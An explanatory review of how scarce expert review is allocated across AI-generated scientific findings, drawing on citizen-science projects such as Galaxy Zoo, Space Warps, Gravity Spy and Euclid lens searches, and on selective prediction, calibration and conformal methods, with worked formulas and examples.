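# Allocating scarce expert review across AI outputs in scientific discovery

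## Why can experts no longer check every AI finding?

AI systems now sort telescope images, propose drugs, search for new materials, prove theorems and draft papers, often faster than qualified people can read the output. A person or program must then choose which outputs an expert reviews and what happens to the rest. Research on this choice developed in largely separate fields. Citizen-science projects had to divide image classification between volunteers and machines, and a branch of machine learning studies when a model should hand a case to a person. More recently, mathematicians and laboratory scientists have faced the same problem with their own AI output.

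A *finding* is one output that somebody could check: a classification, a hypothesis, a proof, a candidate material or a stated result. *Expert review* is a qualified person's judgement of whether a finding is correct, whether it is new, and whether it addresses the question people meant to ask. These judgements take very different amounts of work. Ma (2026) points out in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that a reviewer can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty from the abstract, while checking its claims requires following long chains of reasoning through evidence, methods and assumptions. *Review capacity* is the number of findings the available experts can check in a given period.

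### From generation to experiment

Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He used Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which many language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It picked three drugs, and Peltz picked two from his own reading and experience. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents in science, reports that in tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the system's three blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate.

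Each of those drugs passed through a pipeline. The system generated candidates, and an automatic filter (here, the criticism and ranking) removed some of them. In a longer pipeline, an expert then reviews what remains, and the candidates that pass go on to an experiment or publication. Five drugs are few enough to test, but five thousand would require a *routing rule* to decide which ones a specialist reads. The rule acts between the filter and the expert, and it accepts a finding, discards it, or sends it to a particular person. Reading findings in order of arrival is also a routing rule, though a poor one. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also gives experts a short-term role just before the laboratory, where practical knowledge of experiments could help them prune AI systems' proposals and reorder the rest.

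A filter can let through a wrong finding, which is a *false positive*, or throw away a correct one, which is a *false negative*. (Papers that treat the error as the thing to detect swap the two names.) A false positive takes up some hours of an expert's time or, if no expert reads it, puts a mistake into circulation. A false negative may mean that a discovery is lost, usually without anyone knowing.

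How much a filter helps depends on the *base rate*, the share of findings that are correct, or equally the share that are wrong, before anyone checks. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the number of findings an expert must read to obtain one correct one:

reviews per correct finding = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

Here p is the share of findings that are correct, r the share of wrong findings that the filter rejects, and f the share of correct findings that it rejects by mistake. If one finding in 20 is correct and there is no filter, the expert reads 20 findings for each correct one. A filter that rejects 70% of the wrong findings and 5% of the correct ones reduces this to 7. If half the findings are correct, the same filter only reduces the number from 2 to about 1.3.

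Many routing rules use the AI system's *confidence*, its own estimate of the probability that a finding is right. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the findings it gives 90% confidence turn out correct. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, gives a confidence score for each aspect of a prediction, and researchers use these scores to judge when to turn to other methods. Google DeepMind concedes that calibration remains unsolved for more open-ended scientific reasoning.

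### The rate argument

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, compare two rates to explain why the shortage of reviewers should get worse rather than ease as everyone adjusts. Let g be the cost of generating one finding, a the expert hours needed for one competent review, and H the expert hours available in a period. Findings can arrive at a rate of up to the budget divided by g, and reviews can finish at a rate of up to H/a.

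If the cost per finding falls from $1,000 to $100, a laboratory that spends $100,000 a week on generation gets 1,000 findings a week instead of 100. The fall in g does not change H or a, so the experts complete the same number of reviews as before, and the 900 additional findings each week add to the backlog.

Kallel and El Louadi observe that when producing a mathematical claim required a mathematician, claims and their readers came from the same pool of people, so both grew at the same pace. Ma adds that the labour of producing a plausible paper served as a rough filter, because few people would go to that trouble for nothing. Ma's condition for a working system is that the resources needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, stay within what the community has available.

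The argument holds only if H and a stay roughly constant. Kallel and El Louadi wrote about computer-checked mathematics after OpenAI released a batch of such proofs in August 2026. Their a is the effort an expert needs to find out whether a theorem written in a formal language means what mathematicians had asked. Very few people can do this for any one subfield, and they do it unpaid, in time taken from their own research. Kallel and El Louadi admit that fixed capacity is an assumption about the next few years, since more mathematicians will learn to read formal languages over decades. They also acknowledge that their evidence consists of two cases from one company. The algebra applies to any science, but the claim that a will not fall needs separate support in each.

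*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a trial of four AI systems on ten problems that research mathematicians had supplied, with proofs of at most eight pages. The trial left 39 solutions to grade. The organisers recruited about 30 expert referees and had two or three of them verify each solution independently, so grading the answers to ten problems required between 78 and 117 expert readings. The systems could attempt another ten problems whenever someone supplied them, but the referees would have to agree to repeat the work.

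### Cheap ideas, slow tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* makes a more general argument. It divides research into ideation, the search for the best candidate solution, and validation, and argues that AI agents have made the first two abundant and relatively cheap while validation remains slow. An agent can propose a genetic lead for reversing the ageing of cells but cannot establish that it works. Even in automated laboratories, which are expensive and suit only some fields, cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish. Reading an agent's output is also slow. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, says that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole output, and that catching it may take a scientist with deep expertise.

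Google DeepMind builds the agents in question, and the essay is based on interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers. The essay also urges governments to widen access to agents and invest in the laboratories that would test the agents' proposals. The company therefore has an incentive to describe ideas as plentiful. Its account of slow validation is easier to trust, partly because the company is admitting a limitation of its own products and partly because people elsewhere say the same. Cory-Wright of Imperial College London writes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas, though the article offers no measurements.

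The gap varies widely between fields. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, a machine can often verify a candidate at negligible cost as soon as it appears, whereas a biomedical test is slow and expensive and its result settles only part of the question. This contrast holds for checks that a machine can run, but not for the task Kallel and El Louadi discuss, in which a person reads a formal statement and decides whether it is the right one.

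*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists who use AI report saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told *Scientific American* that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on verifying AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. According to Hall's report in the magazine, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI. Even in that sample, fewer than half reported a growing backlog, so the shortage is common but far from universal.

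### Can AI make review cheaper?

AI may reduce the work of checking findings as well as generating them, and some evidence suggests that it does. Nie and colleagues built a filter for mathematical solutions, OSVerify, expecting that confirming a particular error would be easier than finding one. One model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. A second model judges whether each suspected error is real and whether it invalidates the solution. When allowed to reject only a small share of correct solutions, the filter passed 46% fewer wrong ones to human reviewers, on average, than a vote among repeated model judgements did. Each review takes as long as before, but fewer findings need one, which also narrows the gap between the number of findings and experts' capacity to check them. However, the researchers tested the filter on problems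 with known solutions and used those solutions to set its cut-off. A laboratory working on open questions would have to estimate the cut-off from a small sample that its experts had already checked.

Software can directly reduce a, the time an expert needs to review each output. In *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with a report from software that compares a paper's claims with the literature, reworks its derivations and, where possible, runs its code. Alone, the students took 95.6 minutes and found 5.6 problems per paper. With the report, they found 9.4 problems in 24.8 minutes, nearly a fourfold reduction in time. The result calls for some caution because the study was small, the reviewers were students, and the problems that counted came from a reference list that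 annotators had built from claims extracted by the same software.

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used language models to solve a hard problem about AdaBoost, a well-known machine-learning algorithm, by constructing a counterexample. Asking the models to criticise the proposed solution reduced false claims of correctness but did not catch every error. The paper describes the remaining human review as "extremely tedious".

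The gap would stop widening only if a fell as fast as g. Ma doubts that better AI alone can achieve this. An improved generator lets one person produce many more papers, but a person or machine must still apply an improved checker to each one, and checking a complicated claim is hard to divide among many workers. Ma adds that even if the best systems became reliable, paper mills and careless authors could keep using worse ones. This second problem matters much more for a journal, which takes submissions from anybody, than for a laboratory that controls its own generator.

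Even if checking findings took less work, the speed at which people can understand them would still be a limit. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers a future in which AI verifies findings faster than people can understand them. The share of verified findings that anyone understands would then fall, and science would accumulate correct results that nobody could explain or build on.

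### A week with 1,000 findings

In a hypothetical laboratory, an AI system produces 1,000 findings a week, of which 82 are wrong, though nobody knows which. The laboratory has 100 expert hours a week and each review takes two hours, so it can review 50 findings a week. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, the full working week of 50 people, and the current experts would need 20 years to review one year's output.

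Suppose the laboratory picks its 50 findings at random and, generously, that an expert who reads a wrong finding always recognises it as wrong. Since 8.2% of findings are wrong, a random 50 contains 50 × 0.082, or about 4, of the 82 wrong findings. The number varies by chance, mostly between two and six. The other 78 or so go forward as false positives, while the experts spend about 92 of their 100 hours confirming correct findings.

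Faster reviews would still leave most errors in circulation. If the whole speed-up that Yue and colleagues measured carried over to this laboratory, a review would take about 31 minutes and the experts could read 193 findings a week. A random sample of 193 would contain about 16 errors, leaving 66 in circulation. To catch many more with the same staff, the routing rule would have to use information, available before expert review, about which findings are more likely to be wrong.

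## How do citizen-science projects divide work among machines, volunteers and specialists?

Galaxy Zoo, the project that led to the Zooniverse citizen-science platform, began without that kind of information. Starting in July 2007, it asked members of the public to sort pictures of about a million galaxies, mainly into spirals and ellipticals. Masters (2019), in *Twelve Years of Galaxy Zoo*, reports that a median of 40 people classified each image over about eighteen months. Plain round galaxies received as many votes as galaxies that people disagreed about.

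Collecting 40 votes on each galaxy protected the results against careless or unlucky volunteers. Christian, Lintott and colleagues (2012), in *Citizen Science*, add that newcomers had to pass a test before starting, and that astronomers could later give extra weight to volunteers whose answers matched those of experts. But collecting that many votes could not keep up with newer telescopes. Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A*, expect Euclid, a European space telescope, to resolve 1.5 billion galaxies within ten years. At Galaxy Zoo's peak rate of 70,000 classifications an hour, collecting 40 votes on each would take almost a century.

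### When to stop asking

*Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse* (Fortson, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes the two programs that Zooniverse now uses to route work, Caesar and Designator. Caesar reads each classification as it comes in, combines it with earlier ones and any score from a model, and applies rules set by the project's scientists. These rules can lead to *retirement*, the decision that an item has been checked enough and needs no more views. Designator chooses which items to show next and which group of volunteers will see them.

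Even simple rules can save a lot of work. Camera CATalogue, which identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, used to collect five volunteer opinions per picture. Its scientists then trained a model to name the species, and Caesar retired a picture as soon as the first two volunteers agreed with the model. Human effort fell by 43%, while overall accuracy stayed the same.

Supernova Hunters uses its model earlier, to reject candidates that it scores as unlikely to be supernovae. At least ten volunteers then look at each remaining candidate. This is riskier than the arrangement for animal photographs, where two people see every photograph and can overrule the model, because volunteers never see a supernova that the model has wrongly rejected.

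### Weighting each vote

Volunteers in the Space Warps project search images for gravitational lenses, which are massive galaxies that bend the light of galaxies behind them into arcs or rings. The Space Warps Analysis Pipeline (SWAP) keeps a running probability that each image shows a lens, and a vote from a volunteer with a good record changes that probability more. A simple vote count would give careful and careless volunteers equal weight.

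Let p be the current probability. Suppose a volunteer says yes to a share s of the images that do show a lens, and no to a share t of the images that do not. A yes can come about in two ways. Either the image shows a lens and the volunteer recognises it, which has probability p × s, or it shows none and the volunteer is mistaken, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − t). Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

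new p after a yes = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

The arithmetic is easier in odds, meaning the probability of a lens divided by the probability of no lens. The long denominator then cancels, and each vote becomes a multiplication:

new odds after a yes = old odds × s / (1 − t)

new odds after a no = old odds × (1 − s) / t

Suppose volunteers correctly classify 80% of images that show a lens and 90% of those that don't, and an image has a 1% chance of showing one, or odds of 1 to 99. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each no multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. One yes raises the probability to about 7.5%, a second to 39% and a third to 84%. If the first vote is a no, the probability drops to about 0.2%. One yes and one no leave it at about 1.8%, slightly above where it started, because these volunteers rarely say yes to an image without a lens, so a yes shifts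 the odds more than a no. Someone who guesses at random is right half the time on both kinds of image, so their votes don't change the odds.

To find s and t, Space Warps mixes in images whose answer the scientists already know. Some are simulated lenses painted onto real galaxies, and others are ordinary galaxies that might fool a beginner. The estimate of s is

(1 + test lenses recognised) / (2 + test lenses seen)

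and the estimate of t has the same form for images without a lens. A volunteer who has recognised 15 of 18 test lenses and correctly dismissed 26 of 28 other test images gets 16/20 and 27/30, the 80% and 90% of the example. A newcomer who has seen no tests gets one half for both, so their votes have no effect until they have taken some.

Fortson and colleagues cite an earlier Space Warps study, which found that the project could have avoided wrongly dismissing any lenses if at least one highly skilled volunteer had seen each image. This supports choosing which volunteers see each image, as well as counting their votes.

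SWAP's multiplication is valid only if volunteers make mistakes independently. If a galaxy with a natural ring looks like a lens to nearly everybody, ten people will make the same mistake, and SWAP will count their votes as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Adding a model that learns from the votes

*Modeling with the Crowd* (Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues, 2019) describes Galaxy Zoo Express, an experiment that replayed votes from Galaxy Zoo's second phase to test how much volunteer effort SWAP would have saved. Volunteers had judged whether each galaxy was smooth and rounded, with no sign of a disc, and the project had waited for 40 votes on every galaxy. Most galaxies reached a stable verdict much sooner. SWAP would have cut the volunteers' effort by a factor of seven while reproducing more than 95% of the original labels.

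The experiment then added a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. After 12 days of votes, SWAP had labelled over 40,000 galaxies, and the researchers judged the forest accurate enough to start retiring galaxies by itself. With the forest's help, the simulated project retired over 200,000 galaxies in 27 days and needed about 13 million fewer annotations. The forest's labels matched the original labels in over 93% of cases.

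Volunteers assigned those original labels, so the 93% measures agreement with them and is weaker evidence of accuracy. The test also covered only one yes-or-no question. A disagreement rate of up to 7% may matter little in a study of average galaxy shapes, but it could ruin a search for a type of object that appears once in ten thousand.

Galaxy Zoo later started using a related system on its live site. A neural network retrains each week on the volunteers' latest answers. It soon learns to classify the simplest galaxies, and volunteers see more of the complicated ones. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the system gives people the items whose labels should improve the model most.

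One way to choose those items is by the *predictive entropy* of the model's answer, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible classes. It is the negative sum, over all classes, of each probability times its logarithm. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if the model gives two classes 50% each and 0.06 if it gives them 99% and 1%. Dickinson and colleagues found that low entropy tended to go with correct answers. However, active learning selects galaxies to improve the model, and these are not always the ones an astronomer most wants to see. It can also miss galaxies that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

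### Easy items for beginners

Gravity Spy's volunteers classify glitches, bursts of noise that hamper the search for gravitational waves at the two LIGO detectors in the United States. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report in *Gravity Spy* that the project gathered more than 1.4 million glitches between 2015 and 2020, about one per minute of observing. Over the same period, the detectors recorded roughly a hundred events from space.

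In Gravity Spy, a neural network first gives each glitch a probability of belonging to each known class. Glitches that the network has classified confidently go to beginners, whereas in Galaxy Zoo's system the easy galaxies mostly bypass people. Uncertain glitches go to experienced volunteers. Newcomers start with only two classes and unlock more classes and harder glitches as their answers match those of experts. The project retires a glitch when the combined score from the network and the volunteers passes a threshold. If a glitch doesn't reach the threshold within a set number of votes, it moves up to a more advanced group. At the top level, volunteers look for new classes among glitches that neither the network nor other people could identify.

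This uses votes on many items that the network has already classified correctly, but beginners learn from clear examples, and people check some of the network's most confident answers. Every level offers the choice "None of the Above", so even a beginner can reject a wrong answer that the network gave with high confidence.

Gravity Spy now promotes volunteers based on their answers to "golden" items, which experts have classified. The researchers had hoped to save effort by also using the network's most confident classifications as test questions. They gave this up because the network labelled certain glitches wrongly with high confidence. A test based on the network's answers can show only whether volunteers agree with the network, so a volunteer who saw the mistake would have failed.

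Zevin and colleagues report that volunteers have discovered new classes of glitch, working at a level comparable to specialists. The network grew from 19 classes to 23, partly because people could set aside glitches that did not fit the existing classes.

### One search through three tiers

The Euclid lens search used networks, volunteers and experts in turn. Lenses appear in fewer than one galaxy in a thousand, which makes even a very good classifier a poor judge on its own. Walmsley and colleagues point out that a model with 99.9% accuracy would still produce 100,000 false alarms in 100 million galaxies. They searched Euclid's first quick data release, known as Q1, which covers 63 square degrees of sky:

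| Step | Number of objects |
|---|---:|
| Euclid detected | 29,767,644 |
| Cuts on brightness and image quality kept | 1,086,556 |
| Five neural networks scored | 1,086,554 |
| Volunteers viewed | 115,329 |
| Experts viewed | 7,362 |
| Experts graded as definite or probable lenses | 497 |

The initial cuts took little effort, but they also removed some lenses. The brightness limit removed about 90% of the galaxies and about a quarter of the lenses. Another cut discarded everything listed in a star catalogue, which included some bright nearby galaxies. The team discovered this by comparing its results with a separate search for nearby lenses.

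About 1,800 volunteers then looked at 78,214 images the networks had ranked highly and 40,000 the team had drawn at random, with some overlap. SWAP started every image at a probability of 0.05%. It retired an image if its probability fell below 0.001% and at least six people had voted on it, and kept the others in circulation until they had 30 votes. Three no votes from the volunteers in the worked example would be enough to push an image below 0.001%, so the six-vote minimum guarded against dismissing images too soon. Automatic retirement made the project 20–30% more efficient than earlier searches without it.

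Experts graded 2,650 images picked out by volunteers and, without waiting for the volunteers' verdict, 4,712 from each network's top thousand. Ten experts looked at each image. Of the images that volunteers had approved, 26% were definite or probable lenses, compared with about 0.08% of galaxies drawn at random.

The team also used the random images to estimate how many lenses the networks had missed. This *random audit*, a check on items drawn by chance regardless of score, found 31 definite or probable lenses in 40,000 images. At that rate, people looking through all million galaxies would have found about 837 lenses. The actual search found about 500, or 60% of that number. The networks had given high priority to 21 of the 31, which led to a similar estimate of 66%. Neither estimate includes the lenses that the brightness limit had already removed.

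The volunteers seem to have lost much less, rejecting only 8 of the 497 lenses in the final catalogue. But the experts saw few of the images the volunteers rejected, except those a network had ranked near the top, so this count is weak evidence of how many fainter, lower-ranked lenses the volunteers rejected.

The experts were not always right either. The team fitted a physical model of a lens to 374 of the candidates and judged that 59 were probably not lenses. Only seven of those 59 had received the top grade.

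### When expert time sets the threshold

The same collaboration searched Euclid's first full data release in 2026. With the help of 6,975 volunteers and 67 experts, it identified 15,072 definite or probable lenses among 68 million objects (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026, *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*). Two of the networks had improved enough that experts dismissed none of the thousand objects each scored highest. Lines and colleagues still consider the networks less reliable than experts overall.

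Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, estimated that there were around ten thousand detectable lenses and that experts could grade about the same number of images. Experts would therefore have struggled to grade even the real lenses. The team added a second round, in which volunteers graded the candidates that had survived the first. An image from this second round reached an expert only if its score for being a definite or probable lens exceeded 0.87.

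Holloway and colleagues chose that figure to fit the experts' time, and the search missed thousands of lenses as a result. They estimate that the main search found 73% of the definite lenses but only 34% of the definite and probable ones together. They sent images with very high scores from a network or from the first round of volunteers straight to the experts, because each extra stage risked losing a good candidate.

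SWAP's scores did not work as probabilities. Some images went directly to experts because SWAP put the chance that they were not lenses below one in 700 million. In earlier searches, experts had graded between 50% and 85% of such images as definite or probable lenses. Holloway and colleagues explain that the volunteers' skill ratings came from simulated lenses and may not apply to real ones, so they use the scores to rank images. Mistakes shared among volunteers would also make the scores overconfident.

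When 19 experts graded many of the same images, they also differed widely in how readily they gave the top grade. Possible reasons include experience, fatigue and the vague border between "probable" and "possible". The team corrected for this in much the same way that SWAP corrects for volunteers, by comparing each expert's grades with the average of the others'. This adjusts for generous and harsh graders, but it cannot reveal an error that most of the experts share. The team hopes to catch such errors with later observations that split a candidate's light into its spectrum and can confirm whether it is a lens.

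### A queue for professionals

Machine sorting can help professionals directly, without volunteers. ATLAS, a four-telescope sky survey, looks mainly for asteroids that might approach the Earth, but it also detects exploding stars. After several automatic filters, people still had to check between 200 and 400 alerts a day. Heloise Stevance, one of the system's developers, says in the University of Oxford's *AI tool developed at Oxford helps astronomers find supernovae* that this took several hours each day. Stevance, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The ATLAS Virtual Research Assistant*, counted 40,802 alerts over four and a half months of 2024. Only 5.5% were the events outside our galaxy that the team wanted, and nearly 90% were false alarms of various kinds.

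The developers began by asking experienced colleagues how they judged an alert. They then trained two kinds of classifier on the astronomers' past decisions. One estimates the probability that an alert is real (r), and the other the probability that it comes from inside our galaxy (g). The ideal alert has r = 1 and g = 0, and the assistant scores every alert by its distance from that point:

score = 10 × (1 − √((1 − r)² + (0.5g)²) / √1.25)

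The factor of 0.5 gives a mistake about location less weight than a mistake about whether the event is real. An alert with r = 0.9 and g = 0.2 scores 8.7, and one with r = 0.2 and g = 0.5 scores 2.5.

Astronomers look at any alert that scores above 7. Alerts that probably come from our own galaxy go to a lower-priority list. The assistant discards an alert on the first night only if it scores below 1, on the second visit only if its highest score so far is below 2, and from the third visit onwards only if its average score is below 3. The alert that scored 2.5 would stay in the system for at least two visits, during which new measurements could raise or lower its score. This is more forgiving than a single cutoff, because early evidence about a new object is often thin. The database keeps discarded alerts, so astronomers can still retrieve them.

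In tests, 95% of the wanted events fell within the top 15% of the new ranking. With the older image classifier's score, astronomers would have had to read 35% of the list to find as many. In daily use, the assistant cut the workload by 85% and lost less than 0.08% of opportunities for follow-up observations.

The team checks for wrongly discarded events each week, using a program that compares the discarded alerts with the Transient Name Server, a shared register where astronomers report new events. The check can find only events that somebody has reported there, so it would miss any that ATLAS alone saw and then discarded. Euclid's random images avoid this problem, but finding a handful of lenses that way took tens of thousands of views.

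### What proofs and hypotheses lack

All these systems depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce for AI-written hypotheses and proofs. The SWAP volunteer in the worked example needed 46 test images, a few minutes' work, to earn ratings of 80% and 90%. In the imaginary laboratory of the previous section, where a review takes two hours, 46 test reviews would use 92 of the week's 100 expert hours and measure only one reviewer. The laboratory could test reviewers of proofs with solved problems or with errors planted in correct arguments, but a new hypothesis about a disease has no known answer until somebody runs the experiment.

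Repeat votes are practical only when each one takes seconds and many people can cast them. The Q1 search collected about 857,000 classifications, roughly seven per image. The laboratory can do 50 reviews a week, so it would cover only five findings a week if each were read ten times. Even the First Proof trial, which recruited referees for the purpose, obtained only two or three readings per solution.

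The similarity of the items also matters. Volunteers answer the same question about every Space Warps image, so their record on past images is a fair guide to how well they will judge the next one, although skill with simulated lenses carried over imperfectly to real ones. A mathematician's record in number theory is a much weaker guide to how well they would check an argument in geometry, and two hypotheses about the same disease may require different specialists.

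A laboratory could adopt both random audits and direct routes to an expert, since neither needs a crowd or a uniform task. ATLAS is also encouraging, because its experts' ordinary work had already produced tens of thousands of labels. In most groups that generate hypotheses, experts have judged far fewer items and often do not learn for years whether they judged correctly.

### Objects nobody was looking for

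Galaxy Zoo volunteers have also made discoveries beyond the questions they were asked to answer. The most famous began when a volunteer, Hanny van Arkel, noticed a strange object near a spiral galaxy and asked about it. Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object") is a huge cloud of gas still lit by light from a quasar (an extremely bright galactic centre) that has since faded. Other volunteers noticed small green galaxies and organised their own search for more, which helped establish a new class of galaxy, the "peas". Christian and colleagues credit a basic online forum with much of this unplanned science.

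Sorting reduces the chance of such discoveries because fewer people see each image. Suppose one viewer in 20 would notice an odd object and mention it. With 40 viewers, the chance that at least one mentions it is 87%. With six, the number after which Space Warps could retire an image, the chance is 26%, and if a model retires the image without showing it to anyone, the chance is zero. In the Q1 search, nearly nine in ten of the galaxies that the networks scored were never shown to a volunteer. Rarity can also make the remaining viewers less alert.

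Unusual objects can still get through a machine filter. Some of the Euclid networks misclassified odd galaxies as lenses and so ranked them highly, and the team gave experts a button to mark images that were not lenses but were "otherwise interesting". Gravity Spy's route for uncertain glitches is designed to do something similar. Neither method helps when the model confidently assigns an unusual object to a familiar class.

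Retraining can make this worse. Holloway and colleagues warn that networks trained on lenses found by earlier versions may become biased towards those kinds of lens. They added simulated lenses of many shapes to the training data and showed volunteers randomly selected images to check for such biases. People working on another task can fill some of the gaps. In 2024, volunteers describing the shapes of galaxies in other Euclid images could also flag possible lenses. They flagged 814 of 140,000 images, and experts graded 75 of those as definite or probable lenses.

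## When can a model's own confidence decide what experts see?

The laboratory with 1,000 findings a week has no crowd of volunteers, but its AI system can attach a confidence score to each finding. The simplest way to use that score is *selective prediction*, in which the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. The remaining cases are handed to an expert for review, a step called *deferral*.

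### Setting the threshold

Where the threshold should lie depends on what a mistake costs compared with a review. Let accepting a wrong finding cost 1 and a review cost d, in the same units. If a finding has probability q of being correct, accepting it unread has an expected cost of 1 − q. A review costs d whether the finding is right or wrong, provided the expert always judges correctly. (Allowing for fallible experts requires a second input, their accuracy.) A review is the cheaper choice when d is less than 1 − q, which rearranges to:

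defer when q < 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, experts review an output when the model's confidence in it is below 1 − d, where d is the time a review takes divided by the time a wrong finding would waste. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the rule to work from 1957. If a review takes two hours and a wrong finding wastes 40 hours of later work, d is 0.05, and experts should review everything below 95% confidence.

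Experts also don't need to review findings that are very likely to be wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version of the rule for yes-or-no questions, which also has a lower threshold. With d = 0.2, the laboratory would accept findings with confidence above 80%, discard those below 20% and review the rest. The system doesn't have to distinguish 88% from 96%, since the laboratory would accept the finding either way.

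That version treats discarding a correct finding as no worse than accepting a wrong one, which is doubtful in a search for rare discoveries. If discarding a correct finding is ten times as bad as accepting a wrong one, the expected loss from discarding a finding is 10q, which is below 0.2 only when q is below 2%.

Chow's rule also doesn't account for how many findings the experts have time to review. Suppose the system gives 600 of the week's findings 98% confidence, 300 of them 90% and the last 100 only 60%. If those figures are accurate, the three groups contain 12, 30 and 40 errors, which add up to the 82 in the original example. With d = 0.05, the rule would send 400 findings to experts who have time for 50.

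*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that when the share of accepted cases is fixed in advance, the best rule is still a threshold on each case's probability of error, with a lottery among cases exactly at the threshold. The laboratory must accept 95% of its findings, so its threshold is 60% confidence, and it randomly picks 50 of the 100 findings at that level for expert review. About 20 of the 50 will be wrong. A random 50 from the whole week would have contained about four errors, so using the confidence scores gives experts about five times as many errors to catch per hour.

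### What the experts leave unread

*Coverage* is the share of cases the model handles without a person, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives a *risk-coverage curve*. For the laboratory, four points on the curve are:

| Findings reviewed | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 82 | 8.2% |
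| 50 | 95% | 62 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 42 | 4.7% |
| 400 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

The first 100 reviews catch 40 errors, while the next 300 catch only 30. If a laboratory trusted the confidence scores, it could use a curve of errors caught against number of reviews to estimate the benefit of hiring another reviewer.

A model's confidence scores can be judged on ranking and on calibration. They rank well if correct findings tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the findings are correct, so that about 80% of findings scored 0.8 are correct. Halving every score would ruin good calibration but leave the ranking unchanged.

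Suppose that only 93% of the findings in the laboratory's top group are correct, although the system still reports 98%. The group now contains 42 errors instead of 12, and the rule sends none of them to an expert. The experts read their 50 findings from the bottom group and find 20 errors, as they expected, so their results give no sign of a problem. The laboratory accepts 92 errors in total while believing it has accepted 62.

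The ranking in this example is still correct, because 93% is higher than 90% and 60%. The 50 reviews therefore go to the right findings, but the laboratory's estimate of the errors it has missed is wrong. A laboratory with enough experts to follow Chow's rule at d = 0.05 would also make worse decisions, because it would skip 600 findings whose 7% error rate justifies a review.

The *expected calibration error* is a standard summary of such gaps. It is the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each confidence group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Here only the top group is off, by five points, so the result is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03. That would look excellent in a published comparison, but it hides 30 errors a week.

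The errors may also cluster. If all 42 fell among 60 findings of one unfamiliar kind, 70% of those findings would be wrong, and spending the 50 reviews on them would catch 35 errors instead of 20. The confidence scores would then also fail to rank findings by how likely they are to be wrong.

### When abstaining helps some groups more than others

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this kind of clustering in five image and text datasets. They divided each dataset into groups and let a model abstain on more and more of its least confident cases. Average accuracy rose every time, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others and sometimes became less accurate.

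On a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model went from answering everything to answering half, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. On a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. In that group, the model was most confident when it was wrong.

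The cause was often a shortcut that worked for most cases. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube in an X-ray. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't help these patients if the model is confident they are healthy.

Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps by training models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention, which required group labels for the training examples. Their image and text classifiers are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But a model that has learned a shortcut can still be confident where the shortcut fails, and a laboratory looking for new phenomena may not know in advance which groups to label.

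### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. The user collects a *calibration set* of cases with known answers that the model did not train on, and gives each case a misfit score, which measures how badly the model's output fits the true answer. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. For a new case, the method returns every possible answer whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff.

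This set is guaranteed to contain the true answer at least 95% of the time if the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that any ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The true answer's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

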